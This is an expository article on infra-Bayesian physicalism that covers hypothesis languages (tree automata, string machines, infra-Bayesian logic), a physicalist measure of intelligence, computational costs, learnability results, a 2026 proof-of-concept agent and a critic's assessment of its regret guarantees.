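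The numbering of the questions determines which correlations a hypothesis allows. In an earlier example, $p$ prints 1 with probability 0.9, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about $q$ and bets that exactly one of the two programs prints 1. A machine can generate $p$ with coins and then ask question 1 to get $q$. The answer to question 1 is the same whatever the coins show, so $q$ can't depend on $p$ and the expected loss is 0.9. If the machine asks question 1 when $p$ is 0 and question 2 when $p$ is 1, the two answers can differ, so the expected loss is 1.

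The article combined this prior with a different decision rule, which minimizes worst-case regret instead of worst-case loss. The motivating example was a slot machine with no known bounds on its payoffs. Every strategy might earn the minimum payoff, so minimizing worst-case loss gives no basis for choosing between them. The definition of the prior doesn't depend on either rule.

The prior includes only machines that stop with probability 1 whatever the oracle answers, and no general method can recognize them. The article proposes limiting each machine's time, memory, coin tosses or oracle queries, which makes the prior computable but still leaves an enormous number of machines. A second problem is that the machines predict an agent's observations rather than program outputs and physical states. In a physicalist version, each machine could print program outputs and a physical state, and ask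 the oracle for every output that its hypothesis leaves open. Kosoy and Appel don't define such a prior, and it isn't obvious how each machine should specify its own set of physical states.

### Reading a program's syntax tree

Kosoy has also looked for a more restricted language, hoping that agents could efficiently learn hypotheses written in it. She started from finite automata, which learning theorists often use to describe environments because efficient methods exist for learning them. An automaton has a finite number of states, reads symbols one at a time, and looks up its next state in a table.

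An ordinary automaton reads a sequence, such as a record of daily observations. The programs an agent has beliefs about don't form a sequence, but each has a syntax tree. The tree for $(p \text{ XOR } q) \text{ XOR } p$ has an XOR at the top and the three uses of $p$ and $q$ as its leaves. A *bottom-up tree automaton* assigns a state to each leaf, then computes the state of every other node from the states of its children.

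Suppose the states are 0 and 1, and a node's state represents what its piece of the program prints. The table needs one row for $p$, one for $q$ and four for XOR. If the rows for $p$ and $q$ give each state a probability of 1/2, these six rows define a belief about every expression built from $p$, $q$ and XOR, including the approximately five million with ten leaves.

Kosoy found two defects in this approach. The automaton draws a state for each leaf separately, so it assigns probability 1/2 to $p \text{ XOR } p$ printing 1, although the result is always 0. The same error occurs whenever a program uses a subroutine twice or two programs share one.

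The tables can also become very large. An automaton that checks thirty conditions at once, each needing three states, may need $3^{30}$ states, or about 200 trillion. Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024) point out in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* that the time needed to learn such an environment often grows with the number of states, even if a much shorter description exists.

### Graphs and transducers

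A programmer can define a subroutine once and use it many times, but a syntax tree repeats the subroutine at every use. Kosoy therefore replaces trees with *directed acyclic graphs*, in which one node can feed several others and no path leads back to its start. If a program has 30 lines and each combines the previous line with itself, its tree has more than a billion leaves, while its graph has 31 nodes.

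She formulates this in category theory, the mathematics of things that can be composed. One can chain programs together, run them side by side, and copy or discard their results. In this setting, an automaton is any rule that assigns states to data types and functions to programs in a way that respects these operations. As a result, the state it computes for a large program depends only on the states of its parts.

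The designer of a hypothesis language can choose which programs it treats as the same. If it treats a program and a copy with renamed variables as the same program, no hypothesis in the language can assign them different outputs, although some elements of $\Gamma$ do. But Kosoy suspects that finite-state automata are too weak to be useful when the language treats renamed copies this way.

A *transducer* is an automaton that also produces output. Ordinary transducers can only add symbols to the end of their output. In Kosoy's version, each state has variables that hold unfinished pieces of output, and each step builds new pieces from the old ones. It can therefore add a symbol at the front, or build two pieces separately and join them at the end.

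A hypothesis in Kosoy's language is a *string diagram*, made of transducers connected by wires. Each wire carries either a state or a piece of output. Her example is a check that a sequence repeats with period $n$. For a program that prints 0s and 1s, with $n = 20$, the diagram is a chain of 20 transducers. Transducer $k$ checks that the symbols at positions $k$, $k+20$, $k+40$ and so on are equal. If they are, it passes the whole sequence on unchanged. Otherwise it sends an error symbol, which the rest of the chain passes along.

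Each transducer has to track the current place within the period and whether the symbol at its own place was 0, 1 or not yet seen, which takes $20 \cdot 3 + 1 = 61$ states, including an error state. A single automaton for the whole check would have to store the first 20 symbols exactly, because different openings require different continuations.

| Period $n$ | States in the chain, $n(3n+1)$ | Minimum states in a single automaton, $2^n$ |
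|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 32 |
| 10 | 310 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,220 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 4,840 | about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ |

If an agent wrote its hypotheses as single tables, a prior that favors shorter hypotheses would give a period of 40 almost no weight. Kosoy thinks that regular expressions would also need exponential length to describe the check for this period.

### Diagrams that build diagrams

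A chain of transducers can't check whether two sequences $x$ and $y$ are equal, because a transducer with two input sequences processes them separately and can't compare them symbol by symbol. Kosoy's solution relies on the composability of string diagrams, which lets a transducer output a diagram. She adds a special component, the *meta-vertex*, which takes a diagram and some inputs and runs the diagram on them.

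To check whether $x$ and $y$ are equal, one transducer reads $x$ and replaces each symbol with a small transducer. The transducer that replaces a 1 tests whether its input begins with a 1. If so, it removes that 1 and passes on the rest. Otherwise, it reports an error. A final transducer tests whether anything is left over. The meta-vertex then feeds $y$ into this chain.

If $x$ is 011, the chain tests for a 0, then a 1, then another 1. If $y$ is also 011, the transducers shorten it to 11, then to 1, then to nothing, and it passes. If $y$ is 010, the third transducer reports an error. If $y$ is 0110, a 0 remains at the end, and the final test fails.

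The diagram built from $x$ contains no meta-vertex, so this check uses one level of construction. Kosoy argues that one level is also enough to simulate an automaton that reads several tapes at once. With unlimited levels, a machine that keeps building and running new versions of itself could simulate any program and might never stop. She therefore proposes numbering the levels and letting a meta-vertex run only diagrams from levels below its own. Since the numbers can't decrease forever, every machine eventually stops.

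### Correlating copies of a subroutine

Graphs solve the problem of repeated subroutines only where the programmer has marked the repetition. Kosoy also wants outputs to match when a programmer writes out the same subroutine twice, or in two separate programs. She lets the automaton read its random bits from a shared tape instead of tossing new coins for each copy. Two copies of $p$ then read the same bits and get the same state.

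If every subroutine read the same tape from the beginning, unrelated subroutines would also be correlated. If $p$ and $q$ both printed the first bit, they would always agree. Kosoy describes a variant with several labeled tapes, in which the machine stores every bit it has looked up. If $p$ reads tape P and $q$ reads tape Q, the copies of $p$ match one another and $q$ remains independent.

To get an infra-Bayesian version, she replaces the probability distributions in this construction with convex sets of contributions, but she doesn't work out the details. Identical parts of a graph must then resolve their Knightian uncertainty in the same way.

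| How the automaton determines the state of $p$ | Probability that $p \text{ XOR } p$ prints 0 |
|---|---|
| New coin toss for each copy | 0.5 |
| Shared random bits | 1 |
| New Knightian choice for each copy | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Shared Knightian choice | 1 |

Programming-language researchers have met the same question in a different form. Liell-Cock and Staton (2025), in *Compositional Imprecise Probability*, study a small language with two sources of uncertainty. One is a fair coin, and the other is a draw from an urn of balls labelled "true" and "false" in an unknown mix. They compare two programs that each print red, green or blue:

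- The first program draws one ball and tosses the coin. On heads, it prints red if the ball says "true" and green otherwise. On tails, it prints red if the ball says "true" and blue otherwise.
- The second program works in the same way, but it uses a ball from one urn on heads and a ball from a different urn on tails.

In the first program, green and blue are always equally likely, so a ticket that pays \$1 on green and costs its owner \$1 on blue is fair. In the second program, the first urn might contain only "true" balls and the second only "false" balls. The program would then print red or blue with probability 1/2 each, and the ticket would lose 50 cents on average.

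Two natural rules for rewriting programs make these two programs equivalent. The first lets us reorder steps that don't depend on each other, and add or drop steps whose results are unused. The second lets us move a step that begins both branches of an "if" statement to just before the statement, or back into both branches. Starting from the first program, we can move the draw into both branches, rename its result in one of them, and add an unused second draw to each. Moving both draws back out of the branches gives the second program.

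Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by naming each Knightian choice. Draws with the same name come from the same urn and give the same ball, while draws with different names come from different urns. The rewriting rules preserve the names, so the two programs stay distinct. Each program still defines a convex set of distributions, and this set is never wider than the one from the older method, which combines convex sets at every step. They also prove that any further equation between programs would either equate programs with different convex sets or break the rules of composition.

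The question numbers in Kosoy's oracle machines serve the same purpose as these names. In both theories, a hypothesis contains the result of every possible assignment of answers, together with all mixtures of these results. Kosoy's automata could use names to specify case by case whether two copies share a choice. But Liell-Cock and Staton's language has no recursion and no programs that produce other programs, so it doesn't cover the meta-vertex.

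### Running time and an error

These diagrams, with or without meta-vertices, are called string machines. They can produce huge outputs even without building new machines. A transducer that doubles the contents of a variable with each input symbol turns 10 symbols into 1,024. Feeding the result to another such transducer produces $2^{1024}$ symbols, a number with 309 digits. According to the forum version of *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, the original framework had no natural protection against exponential growth.

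Cataltepe and Kosoy limit this growth by assigning a whole number, the *degree*, to every object that a machine handles. The degree works as a measure of size, and the degree of a pair is the sum of the two degrees. In the basic version, a function may never raise the degree. Copying an object of degree 5 would produce a pair of degree 10, so the machine can't do it, but it can freely copy objects of degree 0. Their transducers use linear formulas to track the degrees of unfinished pieces of output.

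With these restrictions, they prove some elementary results about the running time and power of transducers with finitely many states. They also give conditions that guarantee a polynomial running time for machines that build other machines. All these results are for deterministic machines, such as one that checks whether a sequence has period 20, and don't cover a machine that gives the sequence a probability of 0.9 of having that period. Most of an agent's hypotheses are uncertain in this way, so the results don't yet show that an agent could use this language efficiently.

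Kosoy's original proposal also contains an error, which David Jaz Myers pointed out. She had argued that a chain of two transducers is always equivalent to a single transducer, in a setting where machines can handle functions as ordinary data. The argument fails. She expects that a change of setting would repair it, but she has no working version. Without one, diagrams may describe a larger class of machines than transducers do. Her simulation of arbitrary programs also relied on that setting, because the machine's description has to refer to itself.

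The paper with Cataltepe mostly avoids the problem. It counts any finite combination of transducers as a string machine, whether or not a single transducer could replace it, and it uses numbered levels to reduce the need to treat functions as data.

### Hypotheses as formulas

Kosoy has also proposed a language in which hypotheses are logical formulas. In *infra-Bayesian logic*, a formula stands for a convex set of contributions:

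| Formula | Set of contributions |
|---|---|
| True | Total uncertainty over all possibilities |
| False | Only the contribution with no mass at all |
| $A$ and $B$ | The conjunction, which contains the members of both sets |
| $A$ or $B$ | The members of either set and all their weighted averages |
| For some $z$, $A$ | The members of $A$ with the variable $z$ summed out |

The basic version of the language has no "not" or "if ... then". A theory is a list of formulas, or of statements that one formula's set is contained in another's. For example, an agent could describe the relation between three programs with a formula that confines all mass to the universes where $r = p \text{ XOR } q$, and use "and" to combine it with its other beliefs.

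Some laws of logic fail, such as the distributivity of "and" over "or". Let $A$ be "the program certainly prints 0", $B$ be "the program certainly prints 1", and $C$ be "the program prints 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each". The formula "$A$ or $B$" includes all averages of its two parts, so it is total uncertainty, and "$C$ and ($A$ or $B$)" is just $C$. But "$C$ and $A$" allows a mass of at most 1/2 on 0 and none on 1, and "$C$ and $B$" allows at most 1/2 on 1 and none on 0, so "($C$ and $A$) or ($C$ and $B$)" allows a total mass of at most 1/2. If the loss is 1 whatever the program prints, $C$ has an expected loss of 1, while the formula split into cases has an expected loss of 1/2. An agent that reasons in this logic therefore can't argue case by case in the usual way.

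Formulas can also describe how an environment changes. Researchers who developed Kosoy's idea with her help give an example with two states, $A$ and $B$, in which the environment tends to switch state at every step. The formula for the next state after $A$ is "certainly $B$, or $B$ with probability 2/3". Because "or" includes averages, the probability of a switch can be anything from 2/3 to 1. An agent that knows the starting state can work out where switching at every step would lead after $t$ steps, but it can be sure only that this state has a probability of at least $(2/3)^t$. This lower limit is about 0.13 after five steps and below 0.02 after ten.

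One proposed prior gives a theory of $\ell$ bits a weight proportional to $2^{-2\ell}$. There are $2^\ell$ strings of that length, so together they get a weight at most proportional to $2^{-\ell}$, and the sum over all lengths is finite. The prior excludes theories that no mathematical structure satisfies. If several structures satisfy a theory and lead to different predictions, the agent can either reject the theory or combine the predictions with "or".

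Kosoy adds that a theory should be able to introduce abbreviations for terms it uses repeatedly. Abbreviations don't change what the language can express, but removing them can make a theory exponentially longer. Using them has the same effect as replacing trees with graphs.

Reasoning in infra-Bayesian logic might be easier than ordinary logical reasoning in at least one case. Checking whether a list of statements in ordinary propositional logic is consistent is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Kosoy conjectures that an efficient method exists for infra-Bayesian formulas whose sets are defined only by linear equations between probabilities, with no inequalities beyond those that all probabilities satisfy.

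Kosoy's evidence comes from a related logic in which formulas stand for linear subspaces, such as lines and planes through one point. "And" means intersection, and "or" means the smallest subspace that contains both. The dimensions of "$A$ and $B$" and "$A$ or $B$" always have the same sum as the dimensions of $A$ and $B$. A consistent theory therefore gives a solution to a system of linear equations and inequalities, and a computer can solve such systems quickly. Kosoy conjectures that, conversely, a theory is consistent whenever its system has a solution, but she has only part of a proof.

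### The search for a semantics

Kosoy first proposed a higher-order logic, in which formulas can also be about beliefs. For example, a formula could assert that some belief about $p$ and $q$ has a certain property. A logic needs a *semantics*, a rule that assigns a mathematical object to every formula and a well-behaved function to every operation. In infra-Bayesian logic, these functions should at least be continuous, so that a small change in the inputs makes only a small change in the result. Continuity is not a problem when all the sets are finite, but it becomes one once formulas can be about beliefs, because even two possible outputs allow infinitely many beliefs.

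The operation "and" is not continuous. For a quantity between 0 and 1, take the formulas "it is certainly 0.49" and "it is certainly 0.51". No contribution with nonzero mass satisfies both, so joining them with "and" gives "false". The result stays "false" as the two values move closer together, then jumps to "it is certainly 0.5" when both reach 0.5. If the loss is 1 for every value, the expected loss jumps from 0 to 1. "For all" and the substitution of a function into a formula have similar jumps.

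One of several attempts to repair Kosoy's idea was to allow discontinuous functions, but then the result of a substitution can depend on how many steps it takes. Let $g$ send numbers below 1/2 to 0 and all others to 1. Let $f$ send numbers below 1/3 to 0, numbers in $[1/3, 2/3)$ to 1/2, and the rest to 1. Take the formula "the value is at most 1/2". If we substitute the composite $g \circ f$ in one step, the formula holds for numbers up to 1/3. If we substitute $g$ first and then $f$, it holds for numbers up to 2/3. The results differ because the sets have to be closed, so each substitution adds any missing boundary points, and $f$ sends a whole interval to the boundary point 1/2. Allowing only functions that jump in one direction doesn't help, because $f$ and $g$ are both of this kind.

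Another repair requires any set that contains a full mass at one point to also contain a mass of $1/(1+d)$ at every point a distance $d$ away. The formulas "certainly 0.49" and "certainly 0.51" then both allow a mass of 0.99 at 0.5, so "and" no longer gives "false", and it is provably continuous. However, a belief that the value is certainly 1 also allows a mass of 1/2 at 0, so the repair works only with loss functions that change slowly from one value to the next.

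This repair also requires a limit on how much an operation can stretch the distance between beliefs, because the stretch factors multiply when one operation follows another. The researchers tried allowing no stretching, but "and" can turn a change of 1/2 in its inputs into a change of at least 2/3 in its result. When they allowed functions that stretch distances by up to a factor of 2, the order of substitution mattered again.

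They found no semantics that works for the higher-order logic, and they don't know whether the obstacles are technical or more fundamental. The first-order version, whose formulas can't be about beliefs, works on finite sets and is enough for all their examples. Kosoy and Appel also use finite sets of programs and physical states, so a physicalist prior could use the first-order version, with formulas about pairs of computational universes and physical states.

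## Agents with limited computing power

Kosoy and Appel's agent can be uncertain about what programs output, but it has unlimited time to find the worst case for every policy and compare the results. The framework therefore doesn't model an agent with limited computing power. Kosoy and others have proposed ways to model such an agent, but most of the proposals are unfinished.

### The size of the task

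Suppose an agent makes two decisions, each between two actions, and sees one of two observations after the first action. It can face five histories: the empty one at the start, and one for each combination of first action and observation. Its source code run on each history is a separate program, so $R$ contains at least five programs. Suppose also that $R$ contains no others and that each program prints 0 or 1.

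The bridge transform involves more than the 32 computational universes. It works with pairs $(y, \alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is a set of universes containing $y$, and it tests contributions against every function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$.

| Programs | Universes | Sets of universes | Pairs $(y, \alpha)$ | Functions $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 1,024 | 16,777,216 |
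| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | about 69 billion | about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$ |

With only two physical states, a single contribution for the two-decision agent is a list of about 137 billion numbers. An agent that makes three decisions faces 21 histories, and the number of sets of universes has more than 630,000 digits.

The number of policies grows more slowly. With fair counterfactuals, a policy's score depends only on what the policy does in histories that can arise under it. The two-decision agent has 32 policies but only eight distinct ways of behaving, since it has two choices for the first action and four ways of responding to the observation. In general, $n$ decisions of this kind allow $2^{2^n - 1}$ ways of behaving, which is 128 for three decisions and about $9 \times 10^{307}$ for ten.

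### Physicalist intelligence

Kosoy and Appel use this impractical calculation to define a measure of intelligence. Write $G^*$ for the policy that the code $G$ actually follows, and choose a baseline $\xi$, a probability distribution over policies. The *physicalist intelligence* of $G$ depends on how likely a policy drawn from the baseline is to do at least as well:

$$g(G) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[\text{score}_G(\pi) \le \text{score}_G(G^*)\big].$$

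If one in 1,024 random policies does at least as well as $G^*$, the agent has 10 bits of intelligence, and if all of them do, it has none. For the two-decision agent, suppose the baseline gives each of the 32 policies equal weight and the eight ways of behaving all have different scores. A random policy then has a one-in-eight chance of behaving in the best way, so an agent that behaves that way has 3 bits of intelligence, the most any agent can have in this problem.

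The subscript on the score matters because both scores assume that the agent's code is $G$, so two programs that behave identically can differ in intelligence. In the earlier prison example, suppose the other prisoner runs $G$ and the agent is totally uncertain about every code involved. An agent that runs $G$ and stays silent scores 1 year, against 2 for confessing. It has made the better of two choices, which gives it 1 bit of intelligence under an even baseline. An agent that runs some other code and stays silent scores 3 years, against 2 for confessing, so it has 0 bits.

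Kosoy and Appel suggest that both the prior over hypotheses and the baseline should favour simplicity. A baseline that favours simplicity limits how intelligent a simple agent can be by this measure. The policies that do at least as well as the agent's include its own, so $g(G)$ can't exceed $-\log_2 \xi(G^*)$. If the baseline gives a policy of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, a policy with a 100-bit description has at most 100 bits of intelligence, however well it performs.

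### Why there is no perfect agent

AIXI is an ideal agent for ordinary reinforcement learning, though no computer can run it. Kosoy and Appel see no obvious way to define a physicalist AIXI, because their measure refers to the agent's source code and an uncomputable agent has none. They considered agents that combine a program with a list of uncomputable hints, but this leads to a fixed-point problem. The best policy for an agent depends on what the agent is, including its hints, so writing the best policy into the hints creates a different agent, which may have a different best policy.

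For example, suppose the loss function penalizes whichever of two actions the agent's hint recommends. An agent that follows its hint then always picks the worse action, and rewriting the hint doesn't help. Kosoy and Appel claim that the general problem has no obvious solution, but they don't claim to have proved that it has none.

They expect agents with arbitrarily high finite intelligence to exist once the theory covers an unlimited number of steps. Such an agent would use quining to get its own source code, then search policies by brute force until it found one that scored within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The code stays fixed during the search, so the target score doesn't change. Choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$ should give a more intelligent agent. This argument is only a short sketch, and a proof would need the infinite version of the framework.

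The infra-Bayesian physicalist definition of intelligence is of little use to a bounded reasoner. With ten binary decisions, a search for the best policy covers about $9 \times 10^{307}$ policies, and scoring each one involves the bridge transform. The definition also ignores thinking time. A program that takes a century to choose an action has the same intelligence as one that follows the same policy and takes a second, provided the hypotheses treat the two codes alike. An agent therefore can't use the measure to decide when to stop thinking.

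One could still use it to grade a limited agent by drawing random policies and counting how many do as well. But for an agent with $g$ bits, finding even one such policy takes about $2^g$ draws, which is more than $10^{30}$ for 100 bits.

### Computing the bridge transform

Some of Kosoy and Appel's theorems make the calculation smaller. An agent can leave out programs whose outputs it can work out from those of other programs, universes its hypothesis excludes, and fine physical detail that depends on programs only through a coarser description. A selfish agent whose beliefs form a Turing law can skip the bridge transform, because its physicalist score equals its ordinary worst-case loss.

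How hard the transform is to compute in general is an open question. A short argument from the definition suggests that the worst cases are very hard, though Kosoy and Appel don't give this argument. Suppose the physical world has a single state, and the agent writes its hypothesis as a compact rule instead of a table. The hypothesis allows every universe in which $p$ prints 0. It also allows a universe in which $p$ prints 1 if the outputs of $n$ other programs satisfy some logical condition $\psi$. The agent is otherwise totally uncertain.

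If some combination of outputs satisfies $\psi$, then $p$ can print either symbol, and the bridge transform allows it not to run. If no combination does, $p$ certainly prints 0, so it counts as running. Deciding whether $p$ must be running therefore requires deciding whether $\psi$ can be satisfied, which is NP-hard. An agent could avoid such cases by using a more restricted language for its hypotheses, but it then couldn't express some hypotheses.

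An agent that runs out of time can use a vaguer hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel proved that enlarging a hypothesis also enlarges its bridge transform, so the worst-case loss can only go up. In the example, the agent could drop $\psi$ and treat all universes as possible. If its loss is 1 when $p$ isn't running and 0 otherwise, it would then compute a loss of 1, although the correct value is 0 if nothing satisfies $\psi$. The agent might spend resources to run a program that already counts as running, but its loss would never exceed the one it computed. This guarantee holds in the original framework. Under the conservative transform of 2025, learning a fact can raise the expected loss, so a vaguer hypothesis can understate it.

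### Priors and guarantees for physicalist agents

An agent with limited time also needs a list of hypotheses that it can evaluate in that time. In a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained that the hypotheses must take less computation than the agent, because the agent has to work with all of them. Running every 30-bit hypothesis for a million steps each would take about $10^{15}$ steps, or twelve days at a billion steps per second. With 40 bits, it would take about 35 years. A physicalist agent would need much longer, because it has to score its policies against each hypothesis instead of running the hypothesis once.

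The true hypothesis may not be short, either. A mathematician who studied infra-Bayesianism for about three months under Kosoy's mentorship, and wrote a mostly critical review of it, pointed out that a physicalist hypothesis has to include beliefs about the outputs of programs as well as the laws of physics. Kosoy replied that any agent needs beliefs about computations, so this doesn't put the framework at a disadvantage to its rivals, and that its hypotheses can leave out the long rules for translating physics into observations. The critic agreed that leaving out these rules makes hypotheses shorter, but remained confused about whether the framework handles simplicity correctly.

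Kosoy has also wondered whether the prior needs physical states. An agent could put its simplicity prior directly on sets of contributions over pairs $(y, \alpha)$, keeping only the sets that the bridge transform would leave unchanged. She thought this might be roughly equivalent. The 2025 version defines hypotheses on such pairs. The agent then doesn't have to compute the transform for each hypothesis, but it still has to find sets that satisfy the conditions.

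Guarantees about learning also need the infinite version of the framework. When Kosoy and Appel published the finite theory, they had extended it as far as countable products of finite sets, such as the set of outputs for an infinite list of programs. Ordinary continuity fails in infinite cases, as the example of converging physical states showed, but a weaker property called Scott-continuity still appears to hold. Roughly, if an agent's beliefs narrow step by step towards a limit, the transformed beliefs narrow towards the transform of that limit.

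In the original article, Kosoy and Appel hoped that physicalist agents would have better regret bounds than ordinary ones, since hypotheses without translation rules are shorter and so should take less evidence to learn. About a year later, Kosoy reported little progress on the framework's open problems, because she had mostly worked on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learners without physicalism. She had found no new problems with the framework.

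### Metacognitive agents

Kosoy's later notes come closest to describing an agent with limited computing power. They start from the problem of traps, which an agent can't learn about by trial and error. She proposes letting the agent practise on its own beliefs first.

In the earlier kind of trap, the first move leads to a loss of either 0 or 1 forever. Suppose the move is a choice between two doors, and the agent's prior gives a weight of 0.7 to the left door being the good one. If the agent can quickly compute what its prior predicts after any history, it can simulate many lives and find that the left door loses 0.3 on average and the right door 0.7. A case this small doesn't require simulation, but twenty decisions like those of the earlier agent produce about $10^{12}$ sequences of actions and observations, and simulating a sample of them could replace an exhaustive calculation.

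Kosoy's sketch treats the prediction after each history as a program that the agent can run and have beliefs about. The agent therefore has a second prior, whose hypotheses, which she calls metahypotheses, are about these programs. She thinks there is probably an efficient learning algorithm if each metahypothesis is a small finite-state machine with Knightian uncertainty and some further assumptions hold. By running the programs as thought experiments, the agent learns how to deal with the physical world, including its traps. Kosoy compares the two stages to *metalearning* in machine learning, which means learning how to learn.

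This standard differs from low regret. If the agent has enough computing power for practice, its plan approaches the best plan for its prior, but it may still walk through the wrong door and lose 1 forever. More computing power brings the agent closer to what it would have decided after thinking everything through, which is a reasonable standard for a bounded reasoner.

In a related note on the physicalist framework, Kosoy divides the agent into a Simulator, a Learner and a Controller, and its history into two phases, the first of which is training. She calls the resulting definition of learning a candidate for the ultimate standard for agents. The definition again assumes that the agent can ignore the side effects of its computations. Both notes are sketches, and there is no published theorem about either kind of agent.

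### What infra-Bayesian learners can do without physicalism

The theory is more developed for agents with a fixed boundary between themselves and the world. In infra-Bayesian learning, a policy's regret under a hypothesis is its worst-case loss minus the lowest worst-case loss that any policy could achieve. A list of hypotheses is *learnable* if some method of choosing policies brings the average regret per step towards zero for every hypothesis on the list as the agent's horizon grows.

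Slot machines with Knightian uncertainty are learnable. The proof uses an agent that usually plays the arm with the lowest average loss so far and tries the other arms less and less often. Suppose the adversary can make arm A lose at most 0.6 on average and arm B at most 0.7. If the adversary lets B lose only 0.5 for a while, the agent plays B and loses 0.5, less than the 0.6 it could guarantee by playing A. If the adversary then raises B's losses to 0.7, B's average eventually exceeds A's and the agent switches. In the long run, the agent loses at most about 0.6 per round whatever the adversary does.

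Kosoy proved a similar result for environments with finitely many hidden states, as long as the agent can get from any state to any other whatever the adversary does, which rules out traps. Planning in such environments is PSPACE-hard in general, even with ordinary probabilities, so it is at least as hard as the satisfiability problem above. Kosoy regards this as a separate difficulty. She also noted that nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for this class, though she thinks one very likely exists.

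Learning in worlds that predict the agent is a clearer advantage over ordinary methods. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds \$1, and an opaque box holds \$10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's policy exactly, and the agent takes only the opaque box with probability $p$. Taking only the opaque box earns \$$10p$ on average, and taking both earns \$$10p + 1$. Taking both looks better at every $p$, but an agent that always does so earns \$1, while one that always takes only the opaque box earns \$10.

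Many reinforcement learners estimate the value of each action and prefer actions with higher estimates. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved in 2021 that such a learner can converge to a policy only if every action in the policy is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking one box in Newcomb's problem fails this condition, so the learner can't settle on it. An infra-Bayesian learner evaluates whole policies, and according to Kosoy it provably converges to the best reward in repeated games of this kind. The proof requires pseudocausality, which roughly means that the outcome doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising.

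### A working implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presented the first proof-of-concept program. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes, where the environment keeps no state between decisions. The agent stores only the corners of its convex set, since the worst case always lies at one of them. After each observation, it updates each corner separately, which creates no new corners. For each arm of a slot machine, it stores two numbers, one for pulls and one for rewards. To act, it scores a fixed list of candidate policies by their worst-case reward and follows the best one.

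In the first test, the agent's set contained a single distribution, and its choices matched those of a Bayesian agent exactly on four slot machines. The second test was the slot machine with two intervals of payoffs described earlier. In the third, the agent faced Newcomb's problem with predictors of varying accuracy $a$. Always taking one box earns \$$10a$ on average, and always taking both earns \$$(11 - 10a)$, so the agent should switch at an accuracy of 0.55, and it did. The agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so this tested its decision rule without any learning.

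The fourth test did involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for the arms but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table choose whatever looks best at each step. Regret here is relative to an agent that knows the true world.

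| Chance that a world is risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, believes 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, believes 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, believes 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. That arm then earns $0.7 - 10 = -9.3$ on average, so each pull of it adds 9.6 to the regret. The infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls it once, while the Bayesian agent that expects safety pulls it about 63 times.

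In safe worlds, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means 99 pulls of the worse arm out of 100. The infra-Bayesian agent works out which arm has the higher average reward and then avoids it, because that is where a trap would be. If we treat the medians as typical, this caution beats the Bayesian agent that believes 1% of worlds are risky once the true share is above about 6%. A Bayesian agent with the right belief does as well or better in both settings. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is therefore protection against a badly wrong prior, and it has higher regret in nearly every safe world as a result.

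The paper acknowledges that the program works only with small lists of hypotheses and that its regret grows linearly with time. On the slot machine with intervals, for example, the agent always pulls arm 2, so if arm 1 actually pays 0.7 and arm 2 pays 0.4, it falls behind by 0.3 on every pull. This doesn't conflict with the learnability results, which compare the agent's loss with the best worst-case loss. None of the program's hypotheses concern the outputs of other programs, so the program doesn't test the treatment of logical uncertainty.

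### How strong are the guarantees?

The critic who studied under Kosoy concluded that the general guarantees anyone can prove about infra-Bayesian learners are pretty weak, though better than the classical ones. In one of his examples, an agent loses 10 whenever it observes a 1, and an additional 1 whenever it plays Y instead of X. Playing Y never helps. The agent's hypotheses are slot machines with Knightian uncertainty. Its policy is to play Y as long as its observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to play X forever once the pattern breaks.

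This policy has low regret under every hypothesis on the list. If the hypothesis limits the probability of a 1 to below 99%, the adversary can't keep the pattern going for long. If it allows a higher probability, the adversary does more damage by producing a 1 almost every time, which makes the agent lose nearly 10 per round, than by keeping up the pattern, which makes it lose an average of $5 + 1 = 6$. But if the real world alternates, the agent plays Y forever. The regret bound doesn't rule this out, because the agent still does better than in the worst case it prepared for.

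A richer list of hypotheses removes some of these failures. Suppose the observation is 1 exactly at positions not divisible by any square greater than 1, which is about 60.8% of them. No finite-state hypothesis fully describes this sequence, but a simple one gets close by requiring a 0 at every multiple of 4 or 9 and leaving the rest open. Under this hypothesis, the adversary can place a 1 at two thirds of the positions. If the agent had a habit of playing Y on the real sequence, the adversary could produce that sequence, give up $10 \cdot (0.667 - 0.608) \approx 0.59$ per round and gain 1 from the agent's mistake. The agent would then have high regret, so a low-regret learner can't have this habit, though a classical learner with finite-state hypotheses can. It is an open question whether a list short enough for a real agent could cover enough of the world in this way.

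The critic also worried that an agent might touch a hot stove again after burning its hand many times. If something unexpectedly pleasant happens elsewhere, the agent's losses fall below the worst case, and the bound then allows it to touch the stove. Kosoy replied that a natural algorithm would do so only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. She looked for a stricter standard that would rule out this behaviour, but ran into difficulties with her candidates. She tentatively concluded that with a rich enough prior, an agent can never finish learning that the stove always burns, because touching it might have a benefit the agent hasn't seen yet.

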